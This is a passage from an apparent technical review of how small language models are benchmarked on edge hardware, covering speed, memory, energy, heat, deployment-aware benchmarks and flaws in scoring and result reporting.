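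The runtime can affect the figure even more. On a Jetson AGX Thor, Taherin and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits with Hugging Face's Transformers library and with llama.cpp. Transformers computed each token in 33 milliseconds but spent another 30 on other work before starting the next. Llama.cpp took 58.5 milliseconds to compute each token and spent almost no time on other work. Timing only the computation would give 30 tokens per second for Transformers and 17 for llama.cpp, although llama.cpp delivers text slightly faster.

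Peak memory is the most memory a model takes up while running, including weights, cache and working space. The size of the downloaded file leaves out the cache and working space, and a test with a short text misses most of the cache. Llama.cpp reserves room for the longest permitted text at the start, so the same model's memory use can vary widely with that limit. Lu and colleagues set the limit to 2,048 tokens for all their models, which used between 275 MB and 2.5 GB. A larger vocabulary also increases memory use. BLOOM-560M needed 492 MB of working memory, 3.5 times as much as a model with twice its parameters, because it stores a score for each of its 250,880 possible tokens.

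Energy per token is average power multiplied by time and divided by the number of tokens. One watt for one second is one joule. Researchers measure power at different points, as these results for a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B show. The AGX Orin's speed is calculated from its power and energy figures.

| Device | Tokens per second | Joules per token | What the power reading covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
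| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 131.7 | 0.30 | Graphics processor | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 78 | 0.51 | Board's internal sensors | Taherin and colleagues |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10.4 | 0.14 | Battery gauge, screen off | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 9.1 | 1.17 | Whole board | Renney and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 0.27 | Internal supply lines | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
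| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.3 | 0.88 | Whole board | Renney and colleagues |

The last two rows describe the same computer with the same accelerator chip. The speeds nearly agree, but one energy figure is more than three times the other. Tummalapalli and colleagues say their reading of 1.87 watts covers the whole system, but they also list the system's idle power as about 3.5 watts. A computer can't use less power at work than at rest, so their sensor must have missed part of the consumption. The energy figure of 0.88 is therefore more believable.

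The Galaxy's 0.14 joules per token is too low for another reason. The formula counts only the 60 seconds the phone spent writing and leaves out the 91 seconds it spent on prefill. Counting both gives about 0.37 joules per token.

The bandwidth ceiling can help identify results that look wrong. Renney and colleagues report 0.3 tokens per second for this model on a Raspberry Pi 5 without the accelerator. The Pi's memory can deliver about 17 GB per second and the model takes up about 1 GB, so the ceiling is around 17 tokens per second. The reported speed is more than 50 times lower, which suggests a fault in the software or the setup. Their finding that the accelerator makes the Pi up to 40 times more energy-efficient depends on this low speed. Their Jetson Orin Nano result is also surprisingly slow for a board with 102 GB per second of memory bandwidth.

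### Comparing types of processor

Prieto and Abad (2025), in *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models*, ran 11 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on four processors: the GPU and ARM CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, an Intel desktop CPU, and a RaiderChip accelerator. They capped the accelerator's memory bandwidth at the Jetson's. Each result is the average of ten runs of 1,024 generated tokens.

The two CPUs reached about half the speed of the GPU. The ARM chip was faster than the Intel chip at 16 bits but slower at 4 bits. Lower bandwidth may have held the Intel chip back at 16 bits, since 4-bit weights need much less data but take extra arithmetic to unpack. RaiderChip's accelerator beat the GPU by more than 50% at 16 bits and 70% at 4 bits.

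The ARM processor used about 10 watts, compared with about 75 for the Intel computer. Because of this low power use, it produced nearly as many tokens per joule as the graphics processor despite being half as fast. Prieto and Abad measured speed only after the model had processed the prompt, so their results don't show which processor starts replying first.

In a September 2026 study, Khatib and colleagues tested versions of five models on 1,531 MMLU questions, repeating each test five times. They used a Jetson AGX Orin and a server, which they ran with and without its GPU. For the largest models, the server without its GPU needed roughly 17 to 22 milliseconds per prompt token, while the Jetson needed about 1 or less. At those speeds, a 150-token question takes about 3 seconds on the server and about 0.15 seconds or less on the Jetson. The server with its GPU was the fastest option in both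 phases of inference, and every run without a GPU was slower than a GPU run with similar accuracy.

The Jetson used the least energy, and this ranking is fairly reliable even though the measurement methods differed. Khatib and colleagues measured the Jetson's power at the wall socket but counted only the processor and graphics card in the server, so the server's real consumption was higher than they report. The text generation speeds are less certain because the models had to reply with a single option and so generated very little text.

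File size didn't predict speed in this study. On the Jetson, the 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B was faster than the quantized Mistral 7B, although the Llama file is larger. Unpacking quantized weights takes computation that the bandwidth formula doesn't include.

Changing the software that runs a model may also change its answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which switching among five runtimes changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's own tests, switching runtimes changed fewer than 1% of answers. Their models pick from a fixed list, whereas models in the 2026 study wrote replies, which gives differences in settings and formatting many more chances to affect the results.

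### Heat

Phones have no fan and slow down when they get hot. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B on four devices, using it to write the same long essay 20 times in a row with one-second breaks in between. The iPhone 16 Pro started at up to 40.5 tokens per second, averaged about 25 from the third essay on, and ended at 23.7. The Galaxy S24 Ultra fell from a peak of 12.2 to 9.6. Speeds on the laptop and the Raspberry Pi with its accelerator stayed nearly constant.

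An 18,000-token reply would take about 7 minutes at the iPhone's best speed and nearly 13 minutes at its speed when hot. Most of the reply would come at the slower speed, since the essays that heated the phone were only 819 tokens each.

Each device used a different runtime, so the experiment doesn't show that iPhones are 2.3 times as fast as Galaxies. On the Galaxy, Tummalapalli and colleagues made the runtime process the prompt in small pieces to avoid overheating. The Galaxy took 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt, while the iPhone took half a second.

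*EnerInfer* (2026) shows that a phone can generate more text at a slower setting before its case reaches the temperature limit. At full speed, the phone generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching that limit. At a more economical setting, it ran the same model for 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens. A 20-second benchmark would rank the full-speed setting higher, even though someone who wants a long reply would prefer the economical one.

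### Does the order of models change from device to device?

Model rankings seem fairly stable across similar processors. Huang and colleagues compared their three MobileLLM-Flash models with LFM2 models of similar size on a Galaxy S25 and an iPhone 17. In each pair, the model that started replying first on one phone also did so on the other. SLM-Bench, a benchmark that measures accuracy and energy use together, also reports stable rankings across hardware.

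Speed rankings are less stable across different kinds of processor. In Renney and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were about equally fast on the Jetson's graphics processor. On the Raspberry Pi's accelerator, the DeepSeek model ran at 1.5 tokens per second and the Qwen model at 6.3. The two have almost the same design, so the gap probably comes from how well each model was adapted to the chip.

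Rankings can change on a single device too. On the Galaxy S25, MobileLLM-Flash 650M started replying sooner than LFM2 700M with prompts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but slightly later with prompts of 4,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B took longer than the larger SmolLM-1.7B to produce its first token, but less time to produce each token after that.

Parameter counts can't replace speed measurements. Huang and colleagues timed 100 model designs on the Galaxy S25 and found a Kendall correlation of 0.40 between parameter count and time per token, which means the design with fewer parameters was slower in about 30% of pairs. Among released models, Gemma 3 1B was faster than the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Gemma took 3.6 seconds to start replying to a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 4.6 for Qwen, and generated 59 tokens per second, compared with 45.

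## Benchmarks that measure accuracy and running cost together

Someone choosing a model for a phone needs to know how accurate it is and how much time, memory and energy it uses, ideally from the same test of the same model file. A deployment-aware benchmark aims to measure all of these. *MobileAIBench* (Murthy, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example from Salesforce, scored 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of each model on a desktop computer, then measured speed, memory use and battery drain on an iPhone 14.

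Testing every copy is a good idea, but one of the results looks wrong. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, Mistral 7B scores 13.7% at 16 bits, 8.9% at 8 bits and 15.0% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits shouldn't do more damage than rounding to 4. The 8-bit copy is also the outlier on database queries and summaries, so it may have come from a different version of Mistral.

Later benchmarks cover more models or more kinds of resource use. *SLM-Bench* (Pham, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models by accuracy and resource use. Manik and Wang recorded memory use and response time for their seven models. Two other studies evaluate models for a particular job. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) compares models for running a robot tutor, and *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tests whether very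 small models can operate other software.

| Study | Models | Accuracy tests ran on | Costs | Cost tests ran on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues | Up to 7 billion parameters | Desktop | Speed, memory, battery | iPhone 14 |
| Pham and colleagues | 15 | Two server cards, two Jetsons | Time, computation, money, energy and CO2 of fine-tuning | The same four |
| Manik and Wang | 7 | H100 | Seconds per question, memory | H100 |
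| Lamouille and colleagues | 25 | A100 (for MMLU) | Speed, estimated energy | Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, laptop |
| Shahriar and Mastoi | 5 | Not named | Seconds per reply, memory | Unnamed processor |

### How SLM-Bench awards medals

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned 15 models of up to 7 billion parameters, released between 2021 and 2025, on 23 datasets ranging from school science to legal texts. Of the 11 metrics they recorded, six measure the quality of the answers and five measure the time, computation, money and energy that fine-tuning used and the CO2 it emitted. For each metric on each dataset, the top three models receive gold, silver and bronze medals.

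Llama-3.2-1B won the most gold medals. GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from 2021, came second. The much newer Phi-3-3.8B and Gemma-3-1B finished near the bottom, although both were often among the top three for answer quality.

The explanation is in the number of medals available. Twenty of the datasets have two quality metrics each (accuracy and F1), and the three text-writing datasets have four. All 23 have the five resource metrics:

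- golds for quality: 20 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 52
- golds for low resource use: 23 × 5 = 115

Low resource use during fine-tuning earns 69% of the gold medals. On a typical dataset, the most accurate model can win two golds, while a model that uses the fewest resources on every measure wins five, even if its answers are no better than guesses. GPT-Neo-1.3B won the most golds for time and computation.

The five resource metrics also overlap. In the paper's inference table, which covers running the models after training, money, energy and CO2 are fixed multiples of runtime. Every hour costs about $1.58 and uses about 0.13 kWh, whichever model is running. If the fine-tuning figures work the same way, the fastest model wins four golds for its speed alone. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated energy and emissions with standard formulas, and they plan to use sensors in future.

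Medals also don't show the size of a win. A model gets the same gold whether it is 1% faster than the runner-up or twice as fast. When Pham and colleagues gave three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze, Mistral-7B overtook Phi-1.5 in all three categories (quality, computation and resource consumption). They still recommend Phi-1.5 for low-power devices, although it leads on consumption only if you count just the golds.

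A bigger problem for most readers is that these figures are for fine-tuning, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to do. The main paper leaves out inference runtimes because the differences between models were "insignificant", but its appendix lists the time each model took to generate 1,000 tokens. Gemma-3-1B took 2.7 times as long as Phi-1.5, which is a large difference to anyone waiting for a reply.

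The absolute times in the appendix are hard to believe. It lists Phi-1.5 as taking 0.10 hours, or about six minutes, for 1,000 tokens on an Nvidia L4, a data-centre card. That is under 3 tokens per second, but another table in the same paper lists the model's throughput as 1,400. The units or the amount of text may be wrong.

Pham and colleagues also state that the models' relative ranking stays the same across their four hardware setups. Some of this stability comes from the 52 quality medals, which should hardly depend on the processor. All four setups also use Nvidia graphics processors, and two are Jetson AGX Orins that differ in memory.

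Lamouille and colleagues ran 24 models on both a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5, which allows a partial check of whether speed rankings hold on other hardware. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of speeds is 0.98, so the order hardly changes. A few models with adjacent ranks swap places. For example, Qwen3-0.6B is faster than TinyLlama on the Pi 4 (5.7 vs. 4.8 tokens per second) but slightly slower on the Pi 5 (14.2 vs. 14.3). Falcon3 3B moves the most, but two nearly empty replies distorted its average on the Pi 4.

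The claim is therefore believable for closely related processors, but it shouldn't be extended to different kinds of processor, because Renney and colleagues found that two models ran equally fast on a Jetson but differed fourfold in speed on a Raspberry Pi's accelerator.

### A large model's small lead

Manik and Wang measured response time and memory while the models answered questions, which is more useful to someone who wants to run one. They combined the four benchmarks into a weighted score:

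- score = 0.4 × GSM8K + 0.3 × MATH + 0.2 × ARC-Challenge + 0.1 × TruthfulQA

The MATH questions came from the three easiest of its five levels. The table shows each model's best result among the three prompting strategies, on 238 questions per benchmark. "Few-shot" here means that the prompt included solved examples with written reasoning.

| Model | Best prompt | Score | Memory | Seconds per question |
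|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Zero-shot | 77.6 | 48.1 GB | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Few-shot | 75.8 | 14.9 GB | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Few-shot | 68.8 | 9.5 GB | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Few-shot | 63.8 | 15.3 GB | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Few-shot | 62.3 | 57.6 GB | 15 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | Few-shot | 30.2 | 7.1 GB | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Zero-shot | 9.8 | 27.3 GB | 9.6 |

The 26B model scores 1.8 points higher than E4B but uses more than three times the memory and takes about twice as long. The lead isn't statistically significant. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time, and correcting for the seven comparisons Manik and Wang made raises that figure to 85%.

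They also drew 1,000 random subsets of 238 questions from a pool of 500 questions per benchmark, and the 26B model ranked first in 926 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every subset came from the same pool and the MATH questions were identical each time, so any questions that happened to suit the 26B model appeared repeatedly. The 926 wins show that the order is stable within this pool, but the significance test is a better guide to how the models would rank on other questions.

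The choice of weights also affects the ranking. Manik and Wang report that E4B takes the lead if all four benchmarks count equally. On the smaller sample, however, the result is an exact tie, with each model answering 726 of 952 questions correctly. On the larger sample E4B leads by 0.2 points, which is far too small a difference to be meaningful.

Even the tie is partly a result of formatting. On TruthfulQA, the scoring program found no answer in 28% of the 26B model's replies, compared with 4% of E4B's. Among the replies it could read, the 26B model was right about 86% of the time and E4B about 75%. If a developer can force the models to reply with a valid letter, the 26B model would probably lead again.

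The best model also depends on the memory available. Manik and Wang name E4B the best choice for budgets of 16, 24 and 48 GB. The 26B model exceeds the 48 GB budget by less than 0.1 GB. These figures apply only to 16-bit weights. Google estimates that loading the 26B model at 4 bits takes 14.4 GB, which would fit the 16 GB budget but leave little room for a long text. The study does not show whether a 4-bit 26B model beats a 16-bit E4B, which is the choice someone with 16 GB has.

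Manik and Wang also tried reducing everything to one number:

- efficiency = score ÷ (seconds per question × memory)

Gemma 4 E2B scores highest on this measure, with a prompt that asks for reasoning but gives no examples. In such a ratio, low resource use can make up for almost any number of wrong answers. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's efficiency is more than twice that of the 26B model, although its accuracy score is 30.2 and the 26B model's is 77.6. Manik and Wang don't recommend choosing by this ratio alone, and their list of Pareto-efficient configurations is easier to defend. A configuration is on the list if no other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The list includes the 26B model, E4B and several E2B configurations, and readers can decide how much additional resource use a point of accuracy is worth.

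All of these running-cost figures come from an H100 that handled one question at a time. An H100 has 80 GB of very fast memory, so E4B's 3.8 seconds is not a good estimate for a phone. The models' speed ranking may also differ on a phone. E4B was faster than the smaller E2B here largely because it wrote less. On ARC-Challenge with the zero-shot prompt, E4B took 0.15 seconds per question, about long enough to write one letter, while E2B took 1.4 seconds.

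### The token limit and the letter A

Phi-4-Reasoning has 14 billion parameters and was built for mathematics, yet it gets between 1% and 4% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K right. The scoring program found no final answer in 96% to 98% of its replies. Manik and Wang describe this as a failure to work with the shared prompts and scoring rules. The response times point to a simpler cause:

| Model, zero-shot | ARC-Challenge (limit 256 tokens) | GSM8K (limit 512) | MATH (limit 1,024) |
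|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 4.9 s | 9.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 4.1 s | 8.3 s | 16.3 s |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.2 s | 4.9 s | 12.0 s |

When the token limit doubles, the response times of both Phi models double. The models must have been writing up to the limit on nearly every question, so the harness usually cut them off before they finished. Their response times therefore measure how long they took to reach the limit. With a higher limit, they would have been slower and probably far more accurate.

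A more lenient search through Phi-4-Reasoning's replies supports this. With the zero-shot prompt, it found the right answer to 45% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 4% under the strict rule. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 85% and 30%. These are rough estimates because the lenient search may sometimes count a letter or number that the model only mentioned in passing.

One version of the ARC-Challenge prompt included instructions to think step by step, then return a single capital letter with no explanation. When Manik and Wang retested four models with a prompt that allowed a few short steps of reasoning and asked for the letter on the last line, the average score rose from 57.9% to 89.3%.

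The paper reports only the group's average, but it is high enough to show that Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning improved. They averaged 29% with the original prompt, and would have needed at least 79% to produce the reported average even if the two Gemma models in the group had got every question right. A good part of Gemma's lead in the overall table may therefore come from its tendency to answer with one letter.

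In the original TruthfulQA run, the correct answer was option A for all 500 selected questions, so always answering A would have scored 100%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100% with few-shot prompting and both Qwen models scored at least 96% with every prompt, but Gemma 4 26B A4B scored no more than 82%.

Manik and Wang shuffled the options, corrected the prompt and the extraction rule, and ran the test again. Always choosing A now gets 23.8%.

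| Model, few-shot, 500 questions | Original order | Shuffled | No readable answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 100.0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 12.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 82.0% | 69.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.2% | 69.0% | 5.0% |

The models with almost no readable answers had ranked first. Manik and Wang don't explain exactly how this happened, but the original prompt mentioned the permitted letters A to E, and Phi-4-Reasoning often repeated its instructions. The old extraction rule probably picked up a capital A from this repeated text and marked it correct. Gemma lost points because its outputs were actual attempts to answer the questions.

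Manik and Wang replaced the faulty scores in their main results and published both versions. Anyone with the answer key can check for this error before running any models by counting how often each letter is the correct answer.

### A robot tutor on a Raspberry Pi

Lamouille and colleagues wanted a model for the Robot Study Companion, an open-source robot that helps students learn. They tested 25 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly at 4 bits, on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB of memory. They also ran 1,050 MMLU questions from six subjects on an A100 to save time.

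In the teaching test, each model received ten requests, such as finding an analogy for gravity or advising someone struggling with C++. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including clarity, accuracy and use of examples.

| Model | Tokens per second, Pi 4 | MMLU | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 8.7 | 20.2% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.9 | 24.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.5 | 57.2% | 7.8 |
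| Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid (7B) | 2.5 | 54.6% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 23.9% | 7.7 |
| Granite 4 3B | 1.4 | 54.3% | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 49.4% | 8.0 |

Gemma 3 1B got the best teaching score of all 25 models, even though its MMLU score was below chance. Without Nemotron-mini, which scored 0.0% on MMLU because of its formatting, the Spearman correlation between MMLU and teaching scores is about 0.28, below the roughly 0.41 needed for statistical significance with 24 models.

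The MMLU scores are too doubtful to show that teaching well has little to do with knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B gets 23.9% here, whereas Bsharat and colleagues measured 60.3% on the full MMLU. The choice of subjects can't plausibly account for a 36-point difference. Llama 3.2 1B gets 19.0%, more than four standard errors below the score expected from guessing. The scoring program very likely failed to read many answers, as it did for Nemotron-mini. The correlation may be weak because MMLU, run this way, partly measured how models formatted their answers.

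The teaching scores are also hard to compare across model sizes because the prompts differed. In early trials, the smallest models tended to repeat their instructions, so Lamouille and colleagues gave models below 1.4 billion parameters only the question, while larger models also received guidance on the task. Gemma 3 1B may have done better than Mistral 7B partly because it had a different prompt. Lamouille and colleagues rightly warn against comparing models below the 1.4 billion cutoff with those above it.

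Five people also rated the replies of four models. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.967 with GPT-4o-mini's. Two models swapped places, although the paper states that the order was the same. The human raters scored Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid above Mistral 7B (7.04 to 6.81), while GPT-4o-mini scored Mistral higher (8.0 to 7.8). With only four models, the high correlation comes mostly from the human raters and GPT-4o-mini both scoring Gemma 3 270M much lower than the rest. The human raters also put Gemma 3 1B first, so its success isn't just due to the choice of an automatic judge.

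The speeds are more informative than the energy figures. Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid, a mixture-of-experts model, runs about four times as fast as Mistral 7B and would generate a 200-token explanation in 80 seconds instead of more than five minutes. To calculate energy, Lamouille and colleagues estimated the current from the processor's load, with a minimum of 0.6 amperes at 5 volts, or 3 watts. But the published speeds and efficiencies imply only 2.6 to 2.8 watts for several models. The program may have multiplied the current by the chip's much lower internal voltage. If so, the robot would use several times more energy per token than reported, although the models would probably rank in the same order.

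### Can a small model operate other software?

A robot or phone assistant often has to carry out tasks as well as talk. In tool calling, the model writes a command that another program runs, such as adding an item to a to-do list. Shahriar and Mastoi tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 100 tool-calling requests, using five imaginary tools for tasks such as weather reports and email. Each prompt named the right tool and listed all the values, so the model only had to copy them into a JSON object.

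Their program removed formatting marks and surrounding text before checking the command. They ran every model with both greedy decoding and sampling, then measured time and memory separately on an ordinary processor.

| Model | Correct, greedy | Correct, sampling | Seconds for up to 50 tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% | 30.8 | 8.3 GB |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72% | 32% | 10.6 | 3.8 GB |
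| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0% | 7% | 10.4 | 6.5 GB |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 3% | 26.0 | 2.3 GB |
| Phi-1.5 | 0% | 0% | 25.5 | 6.6 GB |

Without the clean-up step, only 5 of the 1,000 replies were valid JSON, all five from Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling. An app that passed replies straight to another program would have failed 99.5% of the time, so the clean-up code matters as much as the choice between the two Qwen models.

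Shahriar and Mastoi consider Qwen2.5-0.5B with greedy decoding the best compromise because it scores 3 points lower than the larger Qwen model but takes about a third of the time. Dividing the time by the success rate gives 15 seconds per working command for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. These figures are meaningful only if an app can retry after a failure and get a different result, but with greedy decoding the model would normally write the same faulty command again.

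Averages can also mislead a developer who needs a model for only one kind of task. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a 75% average success rate under greedy decoding. It succeeded at every calculation, email and to-do request but failed all 20 weather requests, because the program couldn't recover a valid command from its replies. With sampling, it succeeded at 14 of the 20 weather requests.

The results are less informative about the three weaker models. Shahriar and Mastoi didn't use chat templates, although TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat is chat-tuned, and several of the others are base models. A score of 0% shows that these models don't work when run this way, but they might still be able to learn to call tools.

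The resource measurements are even rougher. The models ran with 32-bit instead of 4-bit weights, on a processor the paper doesn't identify. Pythia's weights alone should need 5.7 GB at 32 bits, more than twice the memory listed in the table. Shahriar and Mastoi explain that their figures cover a whole program that had already been running other models, and warn against reading them as model sizes. They mention Raspberry Pis and similar boards as possible uses, but didn't run the tests on any of them.

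### Speed at a fixed accuracy

Comparing speed is much easier when accuracy is held fixed, which is the idea behind MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. In the main category of its test for small language models, every competitor runs Llama 3.1 8B, and the optimised model must reach at least 99% of the 16-bit original's score. MLCommons says the test covers 5,000 articles on edge devices. EE World reports that data-centre tests have targets of 99% or 99.9%.

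Khan and T's tests of Qwen3-0.6B illustrate the effect of such a target. The 16-bit original scored 49.6%, so a target of 99% of that score would be 49.1%. The 8-bit and 6-bit copies would pass, but the 4-bit copy, which scored 36.8%, would fail however fast it ran. Without the target, a chip maker could get the best speed result by rounding the weights so crudely that the answers became useless. The target limits the speed comparison to entries with answers of about the same quality, so the fastest one is the best on that test.

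MLPerf Client applies similar rules to laptops and desktops. In a talk summarised in Techstrong TV's *MLCommons MLPerf Client Overview* (2025), MLCommons director David Kanter said hardware makers could compress the benchmark's Llama model to as few as 4 bits if it still passed a threshold on MMLU. The program sends one request at a time, so large batches can't inflate the speeds. Newer versions add optional tests with the same accuracy requirements as the basic ones, according to MLCommons' *AI benchmark for personal computers*. The latest version covered here, 1.6, came out in April 2026 with updated runtimes, including llama.cpp and Apple's MLX. MLCommons (2026) announced no change to the accuracy rules.

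In June, MLCommons (2026) added language-model tests to MLPerf Mobile for Android, using Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The app measures speed and accuracy on prompts from IFEval and TinyMMLU, a selection of 100 MMLU questions. For now, only the 8B model can use a phone's AI accelerator, and only on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. Other phones use their main processors, so a large gap between two phones' results may partly reflect which chips the app supports.

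An accuracy target detects losses only in the abilities its test measures. A compressed model could meet a target on MMLU, where the answer is one letter, and still make more mistakes than the original in a long chain of reasoning. The test also needs enough questions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would fall below 99% of its original score if it got one more wrong, so a strict target would make little sense on a test as short as TinyMMLU.

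MLPerf is mainly for choosing hardware. It shows which laptop runs a given Llama model fastest, but not whether another model would be better. Comparing models requires applying the same accuracy target to all of them. For example, six of the 25 models that Lamouille and colleagues tested scored at least 50% on MMLU. The fastest of those six on the Raspberry Pi 4 were Qwen3 1.7B and Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid, both at 2.5 tokens per second.

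An energy rating also needs such a target. Ranking the same models by tokens per joule alone would put Gemma 3 270M first, at 3.35, although it scored below chance on MMLU and gave some of the poorest explanations. Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid, which meets the 50% target, generates 0.90 tokens per joule. However, the target is only useful if the test behind it is reliable. Llama 3.2 3B would fail with its 23.9% here but pass with the 60.3% that Bsharat and colleagues measured.

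## What a comparison for constrained devices has to record

Someone with a particular phone or laptop can use a published score only if they know which model file, prompt, settings and software produced it. Most published results leave some of this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric were reported without at least one basic setting, and that 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 51.9% of cases.

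### How far to trust these percentages

The results came from leaderboards, the logs of evaluation programs and direct contributions. Software split each record into single scores and matched different names for the same model or benchmark. For ordinary tests, it checked for only two settings, the sampling temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the token limit from 95.6%.

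This check wrongly counts a likelihood score as incomplete when it lacks the two settings, neither of which applies because likelihood scoring involves no sampling and no written reply. The check is also too lenient, because it counts a result with both settings as complete even if nobody recorded the prompt, the numerical precision or the hardware.

A missing setting may also be public elsewhere. The Open LLM Leaderboard's setup was public, but there are no generation settings in the description of the program that imports its results. The program keeps each model's scores, architecture, precision and parameter count. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own results gave 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' results on the same models and benchmarks. Some developers may have described their settings in the text of a paper, where the software didn't pick them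 up.

The 51.9% refers to 94 of 181 groups of scores. The paper also reports that, of the about 900 model and benchmark pairs with several reports, 7.2% diverged on any metric. The two percentages probably differ so much because many of the pairs have no two scores on the same metric to compare.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often published scores are wrong. The 5% threshold ignores chance, and on a 30-question AIME exam a difference of two questions is 6.7 points. Name matching also causes errors. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. It also deliberately treats quantized copies as the same model, so a difference between 4-bit and 16-bit scores can look like a disagreement between two organisations.

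One of the paper's examples of disagreement is "Llama 3.2", for which Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. That name covers models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may well be for different models.

The lack of second measurements is the more solid finding. Mismatched names could hide some second measurements, but even if the true number were five times higher, more than nine in ten pairs would still have only one source. The collection overrepresents large models and English-language tests, so the share for small models could be somewhat different.

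### A common format for results

Much of this data comes from Every Eval Ever, which also supplied the earlier perplexity example. Batzner and colleagues describe its format, which has one file per evaluation run that records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what each metric means, including whether a higher score is better. A second, optional file holds the prompt, reply and score for every question.

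The format accepts incomplete records, because most existing results would otherwise be excluded. It also keeps conflicting results, so LLaMA-65B's two very different MMLU scores are both valid entries, each recorded with the program that produced it. A converter described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* can link these fuller records to the brief entries on Community Evals.

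Many fields are empty because the record format accepts incomplete records. Averaged over the 31 source formats, the temperature and the token limit are each present 23% of the time, the inference platform 27% and the model's parameter count 3%. These averages give every source format equal weight, although a single source, alphaXiv, supplies 71% of the results. Counted by result, the platform is unknown or missing about 98% of the time. Some of those blanks are correct, because the record format has a separate field for the software that runs a model locally.

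Batzner and colleagues used the format to check how closely they could reproduce official HELM results. They reran Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. They matched the questions using a code computed from the text of the prompt and the correct answer.

On Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item, none of the questions matched between the two runs, even though both runs used the same random seed and the same 1,000 identification numbers. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, put the rows in a different order before the program drew its sample, so the same seed picked different products. Matching the questions by number would have meant comparing answers to unrelated questions.

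On a test of reasoning from simple rules, Pythia's official replies were all recorded as empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and got some answers right. The model had written replies in the official run too, but each began with a line break, which was also the signal to stop, so HELM cut off everything after it. The common format showed that the replies were empty, but the researchers had to check HELM's own files to find out why.

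WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, used random sampling, and the marks agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability:

- p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 4% this gives 92%. The two runs would therefore agree this often by chance if the models were nearly always wrong, so 92% agreement doesn't show that the results are reliable. The runs also weren't quite the same test, since the official files held one reply per question and the rerun produced five.

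Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia, remained unexplained. They could have come from the model file, its precision, the tokenizer or the software, but the official records weren't detailed enough to tell which. With a common format, readers can see that two results conflict and, if the replies were saved, often where. They still can't recover missing settings or detect incorrectly recorded ones from the format alone.

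### The further fields a device needs

Every Eval Ever has optional fields for the version of the local software and for each reply's delay and time to first token. None of its main fields is for the device, memory use or energy, although contributors can add these as extra details. A comparison for constrained devices needs all of the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model file and quantization format | Two "4-bit" copies of a model can give different answers |
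| Runtime and version | It affects speed and memory, and sometimes answers |
| Device, processor used and power mode | One phone can run the same file at very different speeds |
| Context limit, prompt length and reply length | They determine the size of the cache and most of the waiting time |
| Time to first token | Users notice this delay, and decode speed leaves it out |
| Decode speed | It determines how long a reply of a given length takes to write |
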